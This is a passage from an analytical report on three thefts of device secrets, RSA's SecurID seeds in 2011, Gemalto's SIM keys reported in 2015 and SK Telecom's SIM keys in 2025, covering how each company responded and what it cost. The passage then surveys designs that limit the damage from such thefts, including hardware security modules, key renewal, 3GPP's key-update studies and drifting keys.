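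EMC never planned to replace all 40 million tokens, so dividing its $66.3 million charge by that number, which gives $1.66, does not give the price of replacing one. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, estimated that each replacement would cost $1.30, including shipping and support. At that price, replacing the 13 million eligible tokens would have cost about $17 million, a quarter of the charge. Monitoring may have accounted for much of the rest, or tokens may have cost more than Litan estimated.

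The charge equaled a third of RSA's revenue for the quarter, but only 1.4 percent of EMC's. EMC reported record second-quarter results on the same day. RSA's revenue grew 13 percent, and Goulden said the SecurID business had grown too. Silicon UK's *RSA 2012* (2012) reported that Coviello then expected no growth in SecurID for some time, and that he blamed price pressure and the free tokens rather than a loss of trust. A customer that has just received thousands of free tokens does not need to buy more for several years.

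### Whether RSA should have said more in March

The main complaint about RSA was that customers could not judge their own risk. Soon after the announcement, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2011) wrote in *RSA Security, Inc Hacked* that nobody could assess the danger without knowing what was stolen. He added that RSA's tokens could not be upgraded, so a serious breach would force customers to replace them, and many might then choose a competitor. RSA therefore had a commercial reason to keep the matter quiet.

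Experts disagreed about what the thieves had taken and how much it mattered. Jon Oltsik of the Enterprise Strategy Group told Route Fifty that somebody had wanted SecurID's source code "and they got it". Russ Cooper, a researcher at Verizon, thought that even in the worst case the theft would take only "a couple of trailing 9s" off a product that was 99.999 percent reliable. That was far too optimistic if the thieves had seeds. By June, Carr (2011) had concluded from RSA's wording, in *Breach of Trust*, that the attackers "took everything". But RSA had said only that the attackers lacked information held by customers, which doesn't mean they had all the rest.

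RSA said it withheld further details because they "could enable others to try to compromise" its customers' systems. This is a good reason not to describe the stolen files or weaknesses in its network, but a poor reason not to tell customers to treat their seeds as stolen. The thieves already knew what they had, and other attackers couldn't compute codes just from knowing that someone else had the seeds. RSA might also have worried about alerting the thieves to the value of an encrypted file they couldn't open. Curry later said the company had hoped the thieves lacked the key, but RSA did not give this reason at the time.

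A more practical difficulty was that RSA would have had no replacement tokens to offer if it had told every customer in March that their seeds were probably stolen. Customers could still have required a second check at login, restricted remote access or bought another company's product. Switching products would have hurt RSA, but that was the customer's decision.

EMC's explanation of the June offer makes the delay harder to defend. Goulden said that the Lockheed attack had brought "no change in customer risk", and that only customers' sensitivity to risk had changed, partly because of unrelated attacks on companies such as Google and Sony. But Lockheed's announcement was the first public evidence that someone could use the stolen data. Either this was new information to RSA, and the known risk had gone up, or RSA had known in March what customers found out in June, and could have offered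 replacements as soon as production allowed.

Others thought customers shared the blame. Rick Moy of NSS Labs argued that Lockheed had more than two months to deal with its tokens and chose "to do very little". This seems too harsh, because Goulden said Lockheed had followed RSA's advice and had "accelerated" its plans to replace them after the attack, so it apparently already had plans to do so. It is unclear whether Lockheed was slow to order new tokens or RSA was slow to supply them.

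Richard Stiennon, a security analyst, told Dark Reading that RSA had given customers too little information to protect themselves. One technology executive thought large customers had forced the company to act. "They came around, but they came around late," he told the New York Times, as quoted in IAPP's *Admission comes too late some say* (2011). In October Coviello apologised to Congress for the "inconvenience and anxiety" the attack had caused, but maintained that RSA had disclosed it quickly.

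The only attack RSA ever confirmed was on a defence contractor, so it was right about which customers were in most danger, and the order in which it replaced tokens was reasonable. But its silence about the seeds was unreasonable because it kept thousands of other customers from judging their own risk.

### Gemalto's response in 2015

Gemalto first commented on 20 February 2015, the day after The Intercept's story appeared. It said in *Information regarding a publication mentioning a hacking of SIM card encryption keys* (2015) that it had not known about the operation and could not yet verify the report. It published its findings five days later. Gemalto did not recall any cards or offer to replace them, and did not plan to comment further "unless a significant development occurs".

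Gemalto recommended that companies encrypt stored and transmitted keys, use the latest SIM cards and adopt a custom algorithm for each operator. These were sensible measures for future cards, but Gemalto sold newer cards and custom algorithms, and it complained in the same statement that some operators chose their cards on price alone.

Gemalto said that most 2G cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted three to six months. This is a better reason not to recall cards than to think the theft posed little danger. A recall in 2015 would have recovered very few of the prepaid cards whose keys GCHQ collected in 2010, since a subscriber who replaced a card every six months would have gone through about eight more between early 2011 and Gemalto's statement.

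This reasoning doesn't apply to subscribers with long contracts, who may keep a card for many years. Gemalto supplied many of these subscribers through operators in Europe and North America. For them, it relied on its claim that its key files had been secure and its incorrect claim that 3G and 4G cards were safe.

A general recall would have been very expensive. Gemalto made about 2 billion cards a year, so even at one euro per card, replacing one year's production would have cost about €2 billion, most of its 2013 revenue of €2.4 billion. But Gemalto could have offered to replace only long-lived cards from the operators named in GCHQ's documents, or only the cards of customers that had received keys without its secure transfer system. It admitted rare exceptions to the use of that system, but did not publicly identify the operators concerned.

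Operators and governments could also have acted on their own. An operator can issue new cards without the card maker's consent, as SK Telecom did on a huge scale in 2025. It is not known whether any operator replaced cards because of The Intercept's report. Some may have done so quietly or waited for old cards to go out of use. The Dutch government saw no reason to advise people to replace their cards, and the Australian privacy commissioner opened an investigation, but neither is known to have ordered a replacement.

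### Why RSA replaced devices and Gemalto did not

RSA changed its policy after a customer, Lockheed, went public. Lockheed could see attackers entering codes from tokens that its employees still had, and it was large enough for its complaint to matter. Mobile operators, by contrast, cannot detect a spy who passively decrypts calls with a stolen Ki. The lack of a confirmed victim is therefore a poor guide to how many of Gemalto's keys GCHQ used, but it meant that nobody could confront the company with evidence of harm.

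RSA's customers could also leave. Bobby Kuzma, who ran a security company in Florida, told eWEEK that four customers had called him in one morning to ask for alternatives. He had an interest in saying so, since he planned to move them to a competitor's product. But customers that had to hand out new tokens anyway could switch vendors with little extra effort, so RSA had to give them reasons to stay. Mobile subscribers don't choose who makes their SIM cards and usually don't know who does. Their operators could change suppliers, but GCHQ's methods also worked against other card makers, so a new supplier was not obviously safer.

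The thief's identity also mattered. RSA blamed an unnamed foreign state, and the US government helped it investigate. In Gemalto's case, the reported thieves were the British and American intelligence agencies. They knew better than anyone which keys they had, but telling operators which cards to replace would have meant giving up their access.

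## The 2025 theft of SIM keys from SK Telecom

In April 2025, ten years after The Intercept's story about Gemalto, intruders copied the SIM keys of almost every subscriber of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. They took the keys from the operator's own authentication servers.

This theft is much better documented than the earlier two because the South Korean authorities investigated it and published their findings. The science ministry and private experts released their final results on 4 July 2025. The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced its decision in late August.

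### Three years and eight months inside the network

The intruders planted their first malware on 6 August 2021, according to the ministry's findings, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Government: "SKT Negligent in USIM Leak Incident"*. They infected an internet-connected server that SK Telecom used to manage other systems. The server stored usernames and passwords for other servers in plain text. The intruders used these to reach the home subscriber server (HSS), the 4G counterpart of the home location register, in December 2021. They installed BPFDoor there, a program that gives an intruder remote control. Investigators eventually found 33 types of malware on SK Telecom's systems, 27 of them variants of BPFDoor.

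Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) reports the failures that the privacy commission thought had made the theft possible. SK Telecom ran its internet-facing, management, core and internal systems as a single network. Its management servers could connect to the HSS although they had no need to, whereas RSA had a business reason for the link to its seed warehouse. The HSS returned personal data without requiring a password. The intruders installed malware using Dirty COW, a Linux flaw that had been patched in October 2016. SK Telecom installed a vulnerable version of Linux in November 2016 and did not patch it until April 2025.

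The commission also found that SK Telecom had confirmed in February 2022 that hackers had accessed an HSS server, but had not looked for further malware or unusual traffic. According to The Korea Times' *SKT to exempt early termination fees over customer data breach*, the ministry found that the company had discovered an infected server that year and failed to report it.

A commission official gave a different account in July 2026, at a press briefing about the rival operator KT. Ahn (2026), in *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억*, quotes the official as saying that SK Telecom had not knowingly ignored an infection in 2022, and that investigators discovered the old intrusion only while looking into the 2025 theft. The 2025 findings are more reliable because two agencies reached them separately after months of work, and the official did not explain the contradiction.

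On 18 April 2025 the intruders sent 9.82 gigabytes of data out of three HSS servers. SK Telecom noticed the unusually large transfer that day, but too late to stop it. The company told the Korea Internet & Security Agency about the breach on 20 April, although the law requires a report within 24 hours.

The investigators' reports do not explain why the intruders were in the HSS for more than three years before copying the database. The intruders may have been interested in something else at first, or may have taken smaller amounts of data earlier without anyone noticing. A China-based group was suspected in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *27 mil. user records leaked in SK Telecom data breach* (2025).

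### More than 26 million keys in plain text

The authorities published three different totals, which count different things.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| IMSI records in the stolen data | about 26.96 million |
| SIM keys that SK Telecom stored in plain text | 26,144,363 |
| Users whose data leaked | 23,244,649 |

The number of users is lowest because one person can have several SIM cards. Officials said the IMSI total includes the cards in smartwatches and other connected devices (Kan, 2025, *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in South Korean telecom data breach*). It is less clear why there were about 800,000 more IMSI records than keys. The commission's count of users covers only 4G and 5G services, so its count of keys may leave out older cards.

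The commission's figure is the number of keys SK Telecom stored, not the number stolen. But the ministry concluded that the 9.82 gigabytes corresponded to the SIM data of all subscribers, so the thieves probably took all or nearly all of the 26 million keys.

The attackers also obtained OPc, the secret that the common 3G, 4G and 5G algorithms require in addition to Ki. Financial News' *SKT Security, Frustratingly Lax* (2025) lists both Ki and OPc among the 25 types of leaked data. GCHQ, by contrast, may not have had OPc for the key files it intercepted in 2010.

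The keys made up only a small part of the stolen data. At 16 bytes each, one Ki and one OPc for every card come to

26,144,363 × 32 bytes ≈ 840 megabytes,

or less than a tenth of the total. A thief who had taken only these two values and the IMSIs would have caused a much smaller transfer, which SK Telecom might not have noticed.

SK Telecom's two competitors already encrypted their SIM keys, LG Uplus since 2011 and KT since 2014. The commission found that SK Telecom knew this but did not encrypt its own. Encryption might not have stopped intruders who controlled the authentication servers, but it would have forced them to take another step, giving SK Telecom another chance to catch them.

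### What SK Telecom's defences blocked

The breach immediately raised fears that criminals would clone subscribers' SIM cards. On 28 April the American military in South Korea published the *SK Telecom Breach Cyber Threat Advisory* (2025).

SK Telecom had two defences against cloning that did not require new cards. Its SIM protection service stops a copy of a customer's card from working in another phone, and its fraud detection system blocks abnormal attempts to authenticate.

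Only 50,000 subscribers, about 0.2 percent of the total, had signed up for the protection service when the breach began. The ministry also found that the existing version of the fraud detection system could not block every kind of cloning. SK Telecom later extended the protection service to all customers automatically.

The government was too reassuring at first. It said that criminals could not use a cloned card in another phone because the thieves had not taken any IMEIs, the serial numbers that identify individual handsets (Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of Science and ICT Confirms Additional SKT Servers Infected with Malware*). That would be true only if the network checked which phone a card was in, and in April it did so for very few customers.

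The argument weakened further in May, when investigators found malware on a server that held 291,831 IMEIs. They saw no sign that the IMEIs had leaked since 2 December 2024, but they had no firewall logs for the two and a half years before that. Phone makers said nobody could copy a phone using only its IMEI. SK Telecom nevertheless introduced a new version of its fraud detection system much earlier than planned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Malware Found on SKT Servers Containing Personal Data and IMEI*.

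No cloning has been confirmed. In July 2025 the vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, said that investigators had "found no evidence of additional damage from SIM cloning", as quoted in Daum's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*. This is good evidence that there was no widespread fraud, because customers notice when money disappears or their phones stop working.

The absence of known fraud is little evidence against passive eavesdropping, which neither of SK Telecom's defences could detect or block. Eavesdropping is the more worrying possibility because the intruders stayed in the network for years and committed no known fraud, behaving more like spies than criminals. However, no published evidence shows that anyone has used the keys to eavesdrop.

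### Replacing the cards

SK Telecom offered every user a free new SIM card and began handing them out on 28 April, ten days after the theft. Worried customers formed long queues outside its shops. The company stopped signing up new customers so it could concentrate on existing ones, and sent staff to remote areas and to elderly and disabled people.

Customers queued because SK Telecom had so many cards to replace. Even at 100,000 cards a day, replacing the cards of 23 million users would take 230 days, not counting the extra cards in watches and other devices. RSA's replacement programme in 2011 covered at most about 13 million tokens, and RSA could send them in bulk to employers, whereas SK Telecom had to deal with each subscriber. Most customers would have to wait for a new card while the thieves already had their keys, so the protection service and the fraud detection system were essential.

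SK Telecom also began replacing SIM cards before anyone knew how far the intrusion had spread. Investigators had found five infected servers by 29 April and 23 by 19 May, so the company was issuing new Kis, and storing copies of them, while they were still finding malware in its network. None of the official findings suggests that anyone stole the new keys, but an operator that replaces cards before securing its key database risks having to replace them again.

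Shin Min-soo, a professor at Hanyang University, praised SK Telecom at a seminar in October 2026 for using several protections at once. He also criticised it for being slow to detect the breach and inform customers, for confusion during the card replacement, and for early messages that did not tell customers clearly what to do (Park, 2026, *SKT 해킹 후 신뢰회복 대응 돋보여*).

### What the theft cost

| Item | Amount in won | What it covers |
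|---|---|---|
| Fine | 134.8 billion | Inadequate protection of personal data |
| Additional penalty | 9.6 million | Late notice to customers |
| Compensation package | 500 billion | Includes waived termination fees and half-price bills for August 2025 |
| Security budget | 700 billion | Five years, 2025 to 2029 |
| Consumer agency's order | Up to 2.3 trillion | 100,000 won for each affected customer |

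The fine of about $97 million was the largest the privacy commission had ever imposed. It came to 5,800 won ($4) for each affected user. TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach* called it "a drop in the ocean" for a company with second-quarter revenue of 4.34 trillion won.

The compensation package was worth about $367 million, roughly five times what the RSA breach cost EMC. SK Telecom had resisted one part of it, the waiver of early termination fees. Its chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, told parliament in May that up to 2.5 million customers might leave and that waiving a fee of 100,000 won for each would cost 250 billion won. In July the ministry decided that the company had been negligent, as four of its five legal advisers had concluded, and that SK Telecom's contracts therefore entitled customers to leave without paying. The vice minister raised the possibility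 of revoking the company's licence if it refused. Within hours, SK Telecom agreed to waive the fees for customers who left between 19 April and 14 July.

Far fewer people had left by then than Ryu had feared. The Korea Times reported about 650,000 departures, and TelecomTV reported more than 800,000. At 100,000 won each, 800,000 departures would have cost 80 billion won, a third of his estimate.

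SK Telecom's security white paper, *SKT 정보보호백서 2025*, describes the 700 billion won as the company's total information security budget over five years. An operator of this size would have spent part of that even without the theft. KBS World's *SK Telecom Files Administrative Suit Challenging Record Fines over Data Breach* (2026) describes a larger figure, 1.2 trillion won, as spending on security and data protection. But Total Telecom's *SK Telecom to fight regulator over record data breach fine* says this figure includes compensation, and it matches the sum of the 500 billion and the 700 billion.

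In December 2025, the consumer agency ordered SK Telecom to offer each affected customer 50,000 won off their bills and 50,000 won in credits. If all 23 million had accepted, the total would have exceeded the breach's other costs combined, as well as the company's net profit for 2024. SK Telecom was still reviewing the order when Total Telecom reported it, and could contest it.

SK Telecom cut its 2025 sales forecast by 800 billion won, to 17 trillion, and blamed both the compensation package and market conditions. Its operating profit fell by 41.1 percent that year and its net profit by 73 percent. These declines already include much of the spending in the table, so adding the two together would count the same money twice.

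SK Telecom's customer numbers recovered fairly quickly. The share of customers who cancelled each month rose from 0.7 percent before the breach to 1.6 percent after it, then fell to 0.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kim (2026), in *벼랑 끝에서 다시 정상으로*. The number of subscribers grew by 220,000 in the two quarters after its low at the end of 2025. An operator can evidently lose its whole key database and have almost normal customer numbers a year later, so much of the work of making operators protect their keys falls to regulators.

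### Lawsuits and regulation up to late 2026

SK Telecom sued to overturn the fine on 19 January 2026, one day before the deadline. KBS World expected the company to argue that the leak had caused no financial damage and to point to its spending since the leak. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea privacy chief vows to fight SK Telecom suit* that the commission's chair promised to defend the decision two days after the filing. Shin said in October 2026 that the dispute over the company's legal responsibility was continuing.

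The court may have to decide whether a key theft is serious when nobody can show a loss. The commission considers it serious. In July 2026 it fined KT about 54 billion won for a breach in which thieves took money from 368 customers, but ranked that breach one level less serious than SK Telecom's, partly because it was much smaller and no authentication keys had leaked. This approach is sensible, because fines based on proven losses would be lowest when the thief was a spy.

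By the time the commission announced the fine, about 2,000 subscribers had joined three collective applications for mediation of their claims, and more than 600 others had applied individually.

The ministry had ordered SK Telecom to preserve data, but the company handed over two servers in a condition that made forensic analysis impossible, and the ministry said it would ask for a criminal investigation. The privacy commission has since planned separate fines for companies that hide or destroy evidence, and rewards for people who report them. The new rules will apply only to conduct after they take effect.

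According to the white paper, SK Telecom says that by June 2026 it had completed 171 of 257 planned security improvements, including all four that concerned the encryption of SIM keys. It expected to finish the last of the remaining improvements in 2027.

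## Storing and renewing device secrets so that a theft does less harm

SK Telecom says it now encrypts its SIM keys, but encryption is only a first step in protecting a key database. Stronger measures include storing device secrets so that a thief gets fewer of them, replacing the secrets so that stolen copies go out of date, and helping the company notice when someone is using a copy.

### A master key or a list of random keys

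A factory can generate each device secret at random and keep a list, or it can calculate every secret from one master key:

K_i = KDF(MK, ID_i)

Device i holds the key K_i = KDF(MK, ID_i), where MK is the master key, ID_i is the device's serial number, and KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way function that turns one key into many. Someone who extracts K_i from a device cannot work back to MK, so the other devices stay safe. The verifier doesn't need a list of device keys because it can recalculate K_i whenever device i answers a challenge.

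Deriving each device's secret from a master key (MK) removes the bulk file that thieves copied from RSA and SK Telecom. But a 128-bit MK fits into 32 hexadecimal characters, and a thief who copies it gets every device's secret at once, including those of devices the factory has not made yet. A thief interrupted halfway through copying a list of random keys gets only half of them.

MK is usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that computes with keys without releasing them. An intruder who takes over a server connected to the HSM can request calculations but cannot copy MK. How much this helps depends on what the HSM returns. If it returns K_i, the intruder can request each device's secret in turn until they have them all. If it only checks a device's answer and returns yes or no, the intruder learns nothing that helps impersonate the device later.

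A mobile operator's HSM has to return more than that, because the network needs the session keys. It should at least choose the random challenge, RAND, itself. Otherwise an intruder could submit the RANDs from recorded calls and get the keys to decrypt those calls. According to iTecSpec's *Key hierarchy, key derivation, and distribution scheme*, the 5G security standard requires the part of the network that holds K to process it "only in its secure environment". An HSM is one way to meet this requirement.

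An HSM can protect random keys too, by encrypting each one with a key that never leaves the module. A thief then needs both the encrypted list and the HSM's key, whereas MK and some serial numbers are enough to calculate derived keys. A vendor can also delete a random key after delivering it, but it can recalculate a derived key for as long as it has MK. Random keys encrypted by an HSM are therefore safer, provided the vendor can look after a large file and its backups.

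An HSM alone would not have protected RSA's seeds, because RSA had to send them to customers and the HSM would have released them to the server that the intruders controlled. If the HSM had first encrypted each seed with the customer's public key, the server would have handled only data it couldn't decrypt. The same step would protect a SIM maker's key files until they reached the operator. SK Telecom's authentication servers did not need to release keys, so an HSM there would probably have prevented the bulk theft.

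A vendor that uses a master key can limit the damage from a theft by changing the key often. Bellovin wrote in *The RSA SecurID Problem* that a new master secret every day would be great. If RSA made about 27,000 tokens a day, the theft of one day's master key would expose only those tokens. But a vendor that wants to restore customers' lost keys has to keep the old master keys. Four years of daily master keys come to 1,461 keys, or 23 kilobytes, and the theft of that file would expose every token made in those four years.

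### Rate limits and offline backups

A daily limit on the release of seeds would have slowed the theft from RSA, whose seed warehouse answered thousands of requests a second while it was being copied. If the limit had been 54,000 seeds a day, twice what RSA probably needed for new tokens, normal shipments would have left 27,000 a day for a thief. Copying 40 million seeds at that rate would have taken about four years. The machine that holds the seeds has to enforce such a limit, because the intruders at RSA already controlled the server that requested them.

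A patient thief could still copy millions of seeds at 27,000 a day. SK Telecom's intruders had access to its subscriber server for about 1,200 days before the theft, and a thief with that much time could copy 32 million seeds. A better rule would be to release each seed when its token ships, and again only if the customer asks for a replacement copy. That would have protected the seeds of tokens already in use, which were the ones that mattered to RSA's customers.

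Limits on key lookups are less useful for an operator's server, which looks up a large share of its subscribers' keys every day. If the server releases the keys themselves, any limit that allows normal traffic would let a thief copy most of the database within days. Limits also don't protect against someone who intercepts key files on the way to the operator.

Offline storage is simpler and stronger. If RSA had kept its backups on disks in a safe, the intruders could have taken only the seeds of tokens that RSA was shipping at the time, about 190,000 a week. But a customer that lost its own copy of its seeds would have had to wait for somebody to fetch the disk.

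Bellovin also asked how a customer requesting its backup would prove its identity. Checking a SecurID token, the obvious method, would require the vendor to keep another key database. A thief who stole that database could pose as a customer and have the vendor's staff fetch the seeds from the safe. The vendor therefore needs a different check, such as calling a known contact at the customer, which slows recovery further.

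### Doing without the vendor's copy

A verifier does not need to store K if the factory prepares its challenges in advance. The factory picks a list of random challenges for each device, calculates the answers, and stores each challenge with a hash of its answer. It then destroys its copy of K. To check the device, the verifier sends the next challenge, hashes the device's answer, compares the two hashes and crosses off the entry. A thief who copies the list learns the future challenges, but cannot work out the answers from their hashes if the answers are 128 bits long.

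The lists take little storage. One check a day for five years requires 1,826 entries, which at 32 bytes each is 58 kilobytes per device, or 58 gigabytes for a million devices. But every list eventually runs out, and a thief with access to both the list and the device can send the device the challenges early and save the answers.

Storing only hashes of a device's expected answers would not have worked for SecurID, because a token code has only six digits. A thief could hash all million possible codes and see which one matched. It would not work for SIM cards either, because the network needs the session keys themselves, not hashes of them. The method suits devices that return long answers and are checked only occasionally.

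Customers could also generate the secrets themselves. If RSA's customers had done this, RSA would have had no seeds to lose, and a thief would have had to break into as many as 30,000 organisations one at a time. The customers would have needed tokens they could program and a server that accepted seeds without RSA's signature. Some would have chosen bad random numbers or lost the only copy of their seeds. Mobile operators could likewise have programmed their own SIM cards, at a higher cost.

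### Clipper's divided keys

The US government designed a key database for chips in the early 1990s. The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls in a way that let officials with legal authority listen in. Each chip contained an 80-bit secret called a unit key, and the government kept a copy in two parts, U1 and U2:

unit key = U1 ⊕ U2

NIST held one part of each chip's key and the Treasury Department held the other. Each part looks like a random number, so a thief who stole all of NIST's parts would still have had to try all 2^80 possibilities for every chip.

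At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number and the call's session key, which was encrypted with the chip's unit key. It encrypted this whole message with a second key that every chip shared. Officials who had the shared key could read the serial number, request the two parts of the unit key from the agencies and combine them. They could then decrypt the session key and listen to the call.

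Dividing the unit keys protected them only while the parts were separate. Someone at the factory had to have the complete key to write it into the chip. Under the original plan, staff would program about 300 chips in a session and calculate their keys from the chips' serial numbers and two random numbers, one from each agency. Anyone who copied both random numbers could have calculated the keys for the whole session. Once officials had combined a unit key for one wiretap, it could also decrypt that chip's other calls, past and future, so protecting those calls depended on officials deleting the key. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the programme was defunct by 1996, so it provides little evidence of how well the division would have withstood a determined thief.

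The agencies that held the parts of Clipper keys needed to combine them only when officials had authority for a wiretap. RSA could have divided its seed backups in the same way, because customers seldom need them. Splitting keys helps a mobile operator less, because it uses its subscribers' keys all day, and a server that keeps combining the parts is as attractive a target as an ordinary key database. For simple authentication, a device can instead hold two independent secrets and answer two verifiers, each of which knows only one of them. Nobody has to combine the secrets, and a thief has to steal from both verifiers.

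### The secrets Intel keeps for SGX

Intel keeps secrets for a large number of processors. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which Costan and Devadas analyse in *Intel SGX Explained*, protects a program even from the computer's operating system. SGX also provides attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check that the program is running on a genuine Intel chip. The chip gets the key for attestation in three steps.

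1. An offline Intel facility generates a random secret in an HSM, burns it into the processor's fuses and stores a copy. *Key Derivation*, a guide to SGX, says Intel keeps all these secrets in databases.
2. The processor calculates a provisioning key from the secret and proves to an Intel service that it has this key. Intel can check the proof because it can calculate the same key from its copy.
3. The processor receives an attestation key, which it uses from then on to sign evidence about the programs it runs.

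People who check this evidence need only public information, so Intel's database of secrets has a much smaller role than RSA's or an operator's. Intel uses it to enrol chips and doesn't have to consult it for each check. The processor also generates a second secret, which is stored in its fuses and which Intel doesn't keep. The keys that encrypt a program's stored data depend on this second secret, so a theft from Intel would not be enough to decrypt the data.

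A thief with Intel's database could still write software that poses as a genuine processor, enrols with Intel and signs false evidence. Intel could not give the affected chips new secrets because nobody can rewrite the fuses. A firmware update can change the keys that a processor calculates from its secret, which helps if one of those keys leaks, but a thief who has the secret can calculate the new keys too.

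### Why hashing a key protects only the past

A device and its verifier can renew a key without sending each other anything. At agreed times, both replace the current key with its hash and delete the old one:

K_(t+1) = H(K_t)

If a thief steals K_5, a good hash function makes it infeasible to find K_4, the input that H turns into K_5. The thief can easily compute the later keys, however, because K_6 = H(K_5), K_7 = H(K_6) and so on. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) notes that forward-secure protocols generally have this limitation.

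If SK Telecom had renewed its keys like this every month, the thieves of April 2025 could not have used the stolen keys to decrypt calls from March or earlier. The method would not have helped against GCHQ's interception of key files, because those files contained each card's first key, K_0, and anyone who has K_0 can calculate all the others. It would not have helped RSA's customers either, since they needed to protect future token codes.

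To lock out a thief, the new key has to depend on something the thief doesn't know. A card and an operator can create such a value with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, even if someone is listening.

1. The operator picks a random number a and sends g^a, where g is a public value.
2. The card picks a random number b and sends g^b.
3. Both calculate g^(ab), the operator as (g^b)^a and the card as (g^a)^b.

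They do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, or do an equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve. An eavesdropper sees g^a and g^b, but no ordinary computer can find g^(ab) from them in a reasonable time.

### New keys for SIM cards already in use

3GPP's *Study on Long Term Key Update Procedures (LTKUP)* (March 2019) compared six ways to change a SIM card's long-term key, K, remotely. No standard procedure existed for changing it in both the card and the operator's database. An operator had to replace the card or, for an eSIM (a SIM built into the device), have the user download a new profile. Downloading a profile can erase the address book, and it requires the user's consent, so it doesn't suit machines that have no user.

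3GPP recommended two of the six methods for further work. In one, the card and the operator carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange in the same kind of protected messages that operators already use to manage SIM cards. They then calculate

new K = KDF(g^(ab), old K).

A thief who has the old K and only listens cannot calculate the new one. A thief who can also alter messages could run separate exchanges with the card and the operator, and so share a key with each without their knowing. But the card and the operator would then have different keys, and the first authentication to pass directly between them would fail. To prevent that, the thief would have to relay and alter every later authentication, which is much harder than recording radio signals.

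The other method uses spare keys.

1. The card maker writes several Ks into each card and sends the operator only one of them.
2. When the operator wants to change K, it asks the personalisation centre for one of the spares.
3. The operator sends the card a protected message that allows a change, and loads the spare K into its own database.
4. The next authentication fails, because the card is still using the old K. The card then tries its other keys, finds the one that matches and switches to it.

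The card changes its key only after confirming that the operator has the same new key. If their keys differed, the subscriber could make only emergency calls.

The two methods protect against different thefts, according to 3GPP's assessment.

| Where K leaks | Agreeing a new K | Switching to a spare K |
|---|---|---|
| Card factory | Protects | Does not protect |
| Transfer to the operator | Protects | Protects if the thief has lost access |
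| Card in the supply chain | Protects | Protects if the thief has lost access |
| Operator's systems, staff or mistakes | Reduces the risk | Protects if the thief has lost access |
| Card borrowed from the customer | Does not protect | Protects if the thief has lost access |

Spare keys don't protect against a thief in the factory, who can copy them all at once. If an operator had agreed a new K with each card soon after activation, GCHQ couldn't have used its intercepted files to listen to later calls. The operator could also buy cards from a supplier it didn't fully trust, since the supplier's copies of the keys would soon be out of date.

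3GPP nevertheless concluded that no mandatory specifications were needed, which left the decision to operators and card makers. ETSI's *Study on detailed Long Term Key Update Process (LTKUP) detailed solutions* (2024), the European edition of a follow-up by 3GPP, describes the two methods more fully and states that both solve all the problems the first study identified. That overstates what spare keys achieve, because the factory still has a complete set and the keys still have to be sent to the operator. Both methods also require changes to the cards and to the operator's key database. The follow-up leaves the exact commands for the Diffie-Hellman method, the better of the two, "for further study", so that method was still not ready to install five years after the original study.

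### Protecting calls without changing the card

RFC 9678, the optional 5G extension by Arkko and colleagues, leaves K unchanged. During authentication, the phone and the operator's server carry out a new Diffie-Hellman exchange and mix its result, g^(ab), into the session keys. The phone does the extra calculations, so existing SIM cards will work. Both sides have to delete their secret values, a and b, and the session keys when the connection ends.

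A thief who records a call and later steals K can calculate everything that came from the card, but not g^(ab), and so cannot decrypt the call. A thief who already has K can't decrypt new calls just by listening either, and has to get between the phone and the network during authentication and stay there for the rest of the connection.

The extension would therefore have prevented the kind of surveillance that GCHQ's stolen keys made possible if it had existed in 2010 and networks had used it. A thief with K can still impersonate the phone or the network, or interfere with the start of a connection so that the phone and the server go ahead without the extension. Requiring the extension would prevent this downgrade, but older equipment would then stop working. The extension also doesn't cover 5G AKA, another authentication method used in 5G.

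A large enough quantum computer could calculate g^(ab) from the recorded g^a and g^b. The session keys also depend on K, so a spy would need both K and the quantum computer to decrypt recorded calls despite the extension. Arkko and colleagues say a future update could replace Diffie-Hellman with a method that resists quantum computers. That would protect only calls made after the update, so a spy who has stolen K today has a reason to keep recording.

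The remote update that 3GPP studied has a similar weakness. A thief who had stolen the old K and recorded the exchange could use a quantum computer to calculate the new K. The quantum computer alone would not be enough, because the new K depends on the old K as well as on g^(ab).

### Detecting a copied token

A SecurID token cannot take part in any of these exchanges because it receives no input. *Drifting Keys* (Bowers, Juels and colleagues, 2013) proposed a way to detect copies of such a token instead. Two of its four authors worked at RSA's research laboratory, and the paper cites the 2011 breach as a motivation.

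The token keeps its seed and also stores a few extra bits, for example seven. Every day it replaces one with a new random bit, so all seven are replaced within a week. It includes information about these bits in the codes it displays, and the server keeps track of them. A thief who copies the token starts with the same bits but cannot predict how the real token's bits will change.

Suppose a thief copies a token completely, the token changes three bits over the next three days, and the user then logs in. If each code revealed all seven bits, the server would now know the three new ones. A thief who logged in that evening would have to guess them, with a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three right. After n changes, up to seven, the chance of catching the thief is

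1 − 2^(−n).

If the thief logs in before the user, the server may accept the false bits and detect the conflict only at the user's next login. The conflict shows that a copy exists, but not which of the two logins was genuine.

An eight-digit code has little room for extra data. Bowers and colleagues therefore had each code carry only one, two or three bits, calculated from the token's seven, and had the server work out the rest over several logins. They simulated this using the login records of nearly 56,000 tokens at a large company, covering about three months of 2012. The simulated attacker could copy any token and choose a favourable moment to use it. The server detected between 18 and 85 percent of attacks, depending on the settings. In one set of tests, in which a bit changed every three days and the attacker waited at least nine days, the detection rate rose from 36 percent with one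 bit per code to 78 percent with three.

These rates are too low to protect any one user but high enough to reveal the theft of a database. If the server has an 18 percent chance of detecting each copy, and the attacks are independent, the chance that it misses all of ten copies is 0.82^10, or about 14 percent, and with 24 copies it is below 1 percent. RSA and its customers argued for months about whether the thieves had usable seeds. Drifting keys could have given them evidence as soon as someone started using copies.

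Drifting keys would have required new tokens with a source of random numbers. EMC patented a related idea, Rivest and Juels's *Key Update with Compromise Detection* (2014). Drifting keys would not reveal passive eavesdropping on calls. According to 3GPP, operators already have other ways to notice a cloned SIM card, such as spotting the same subscription in two distant places.

### How often to renew a key

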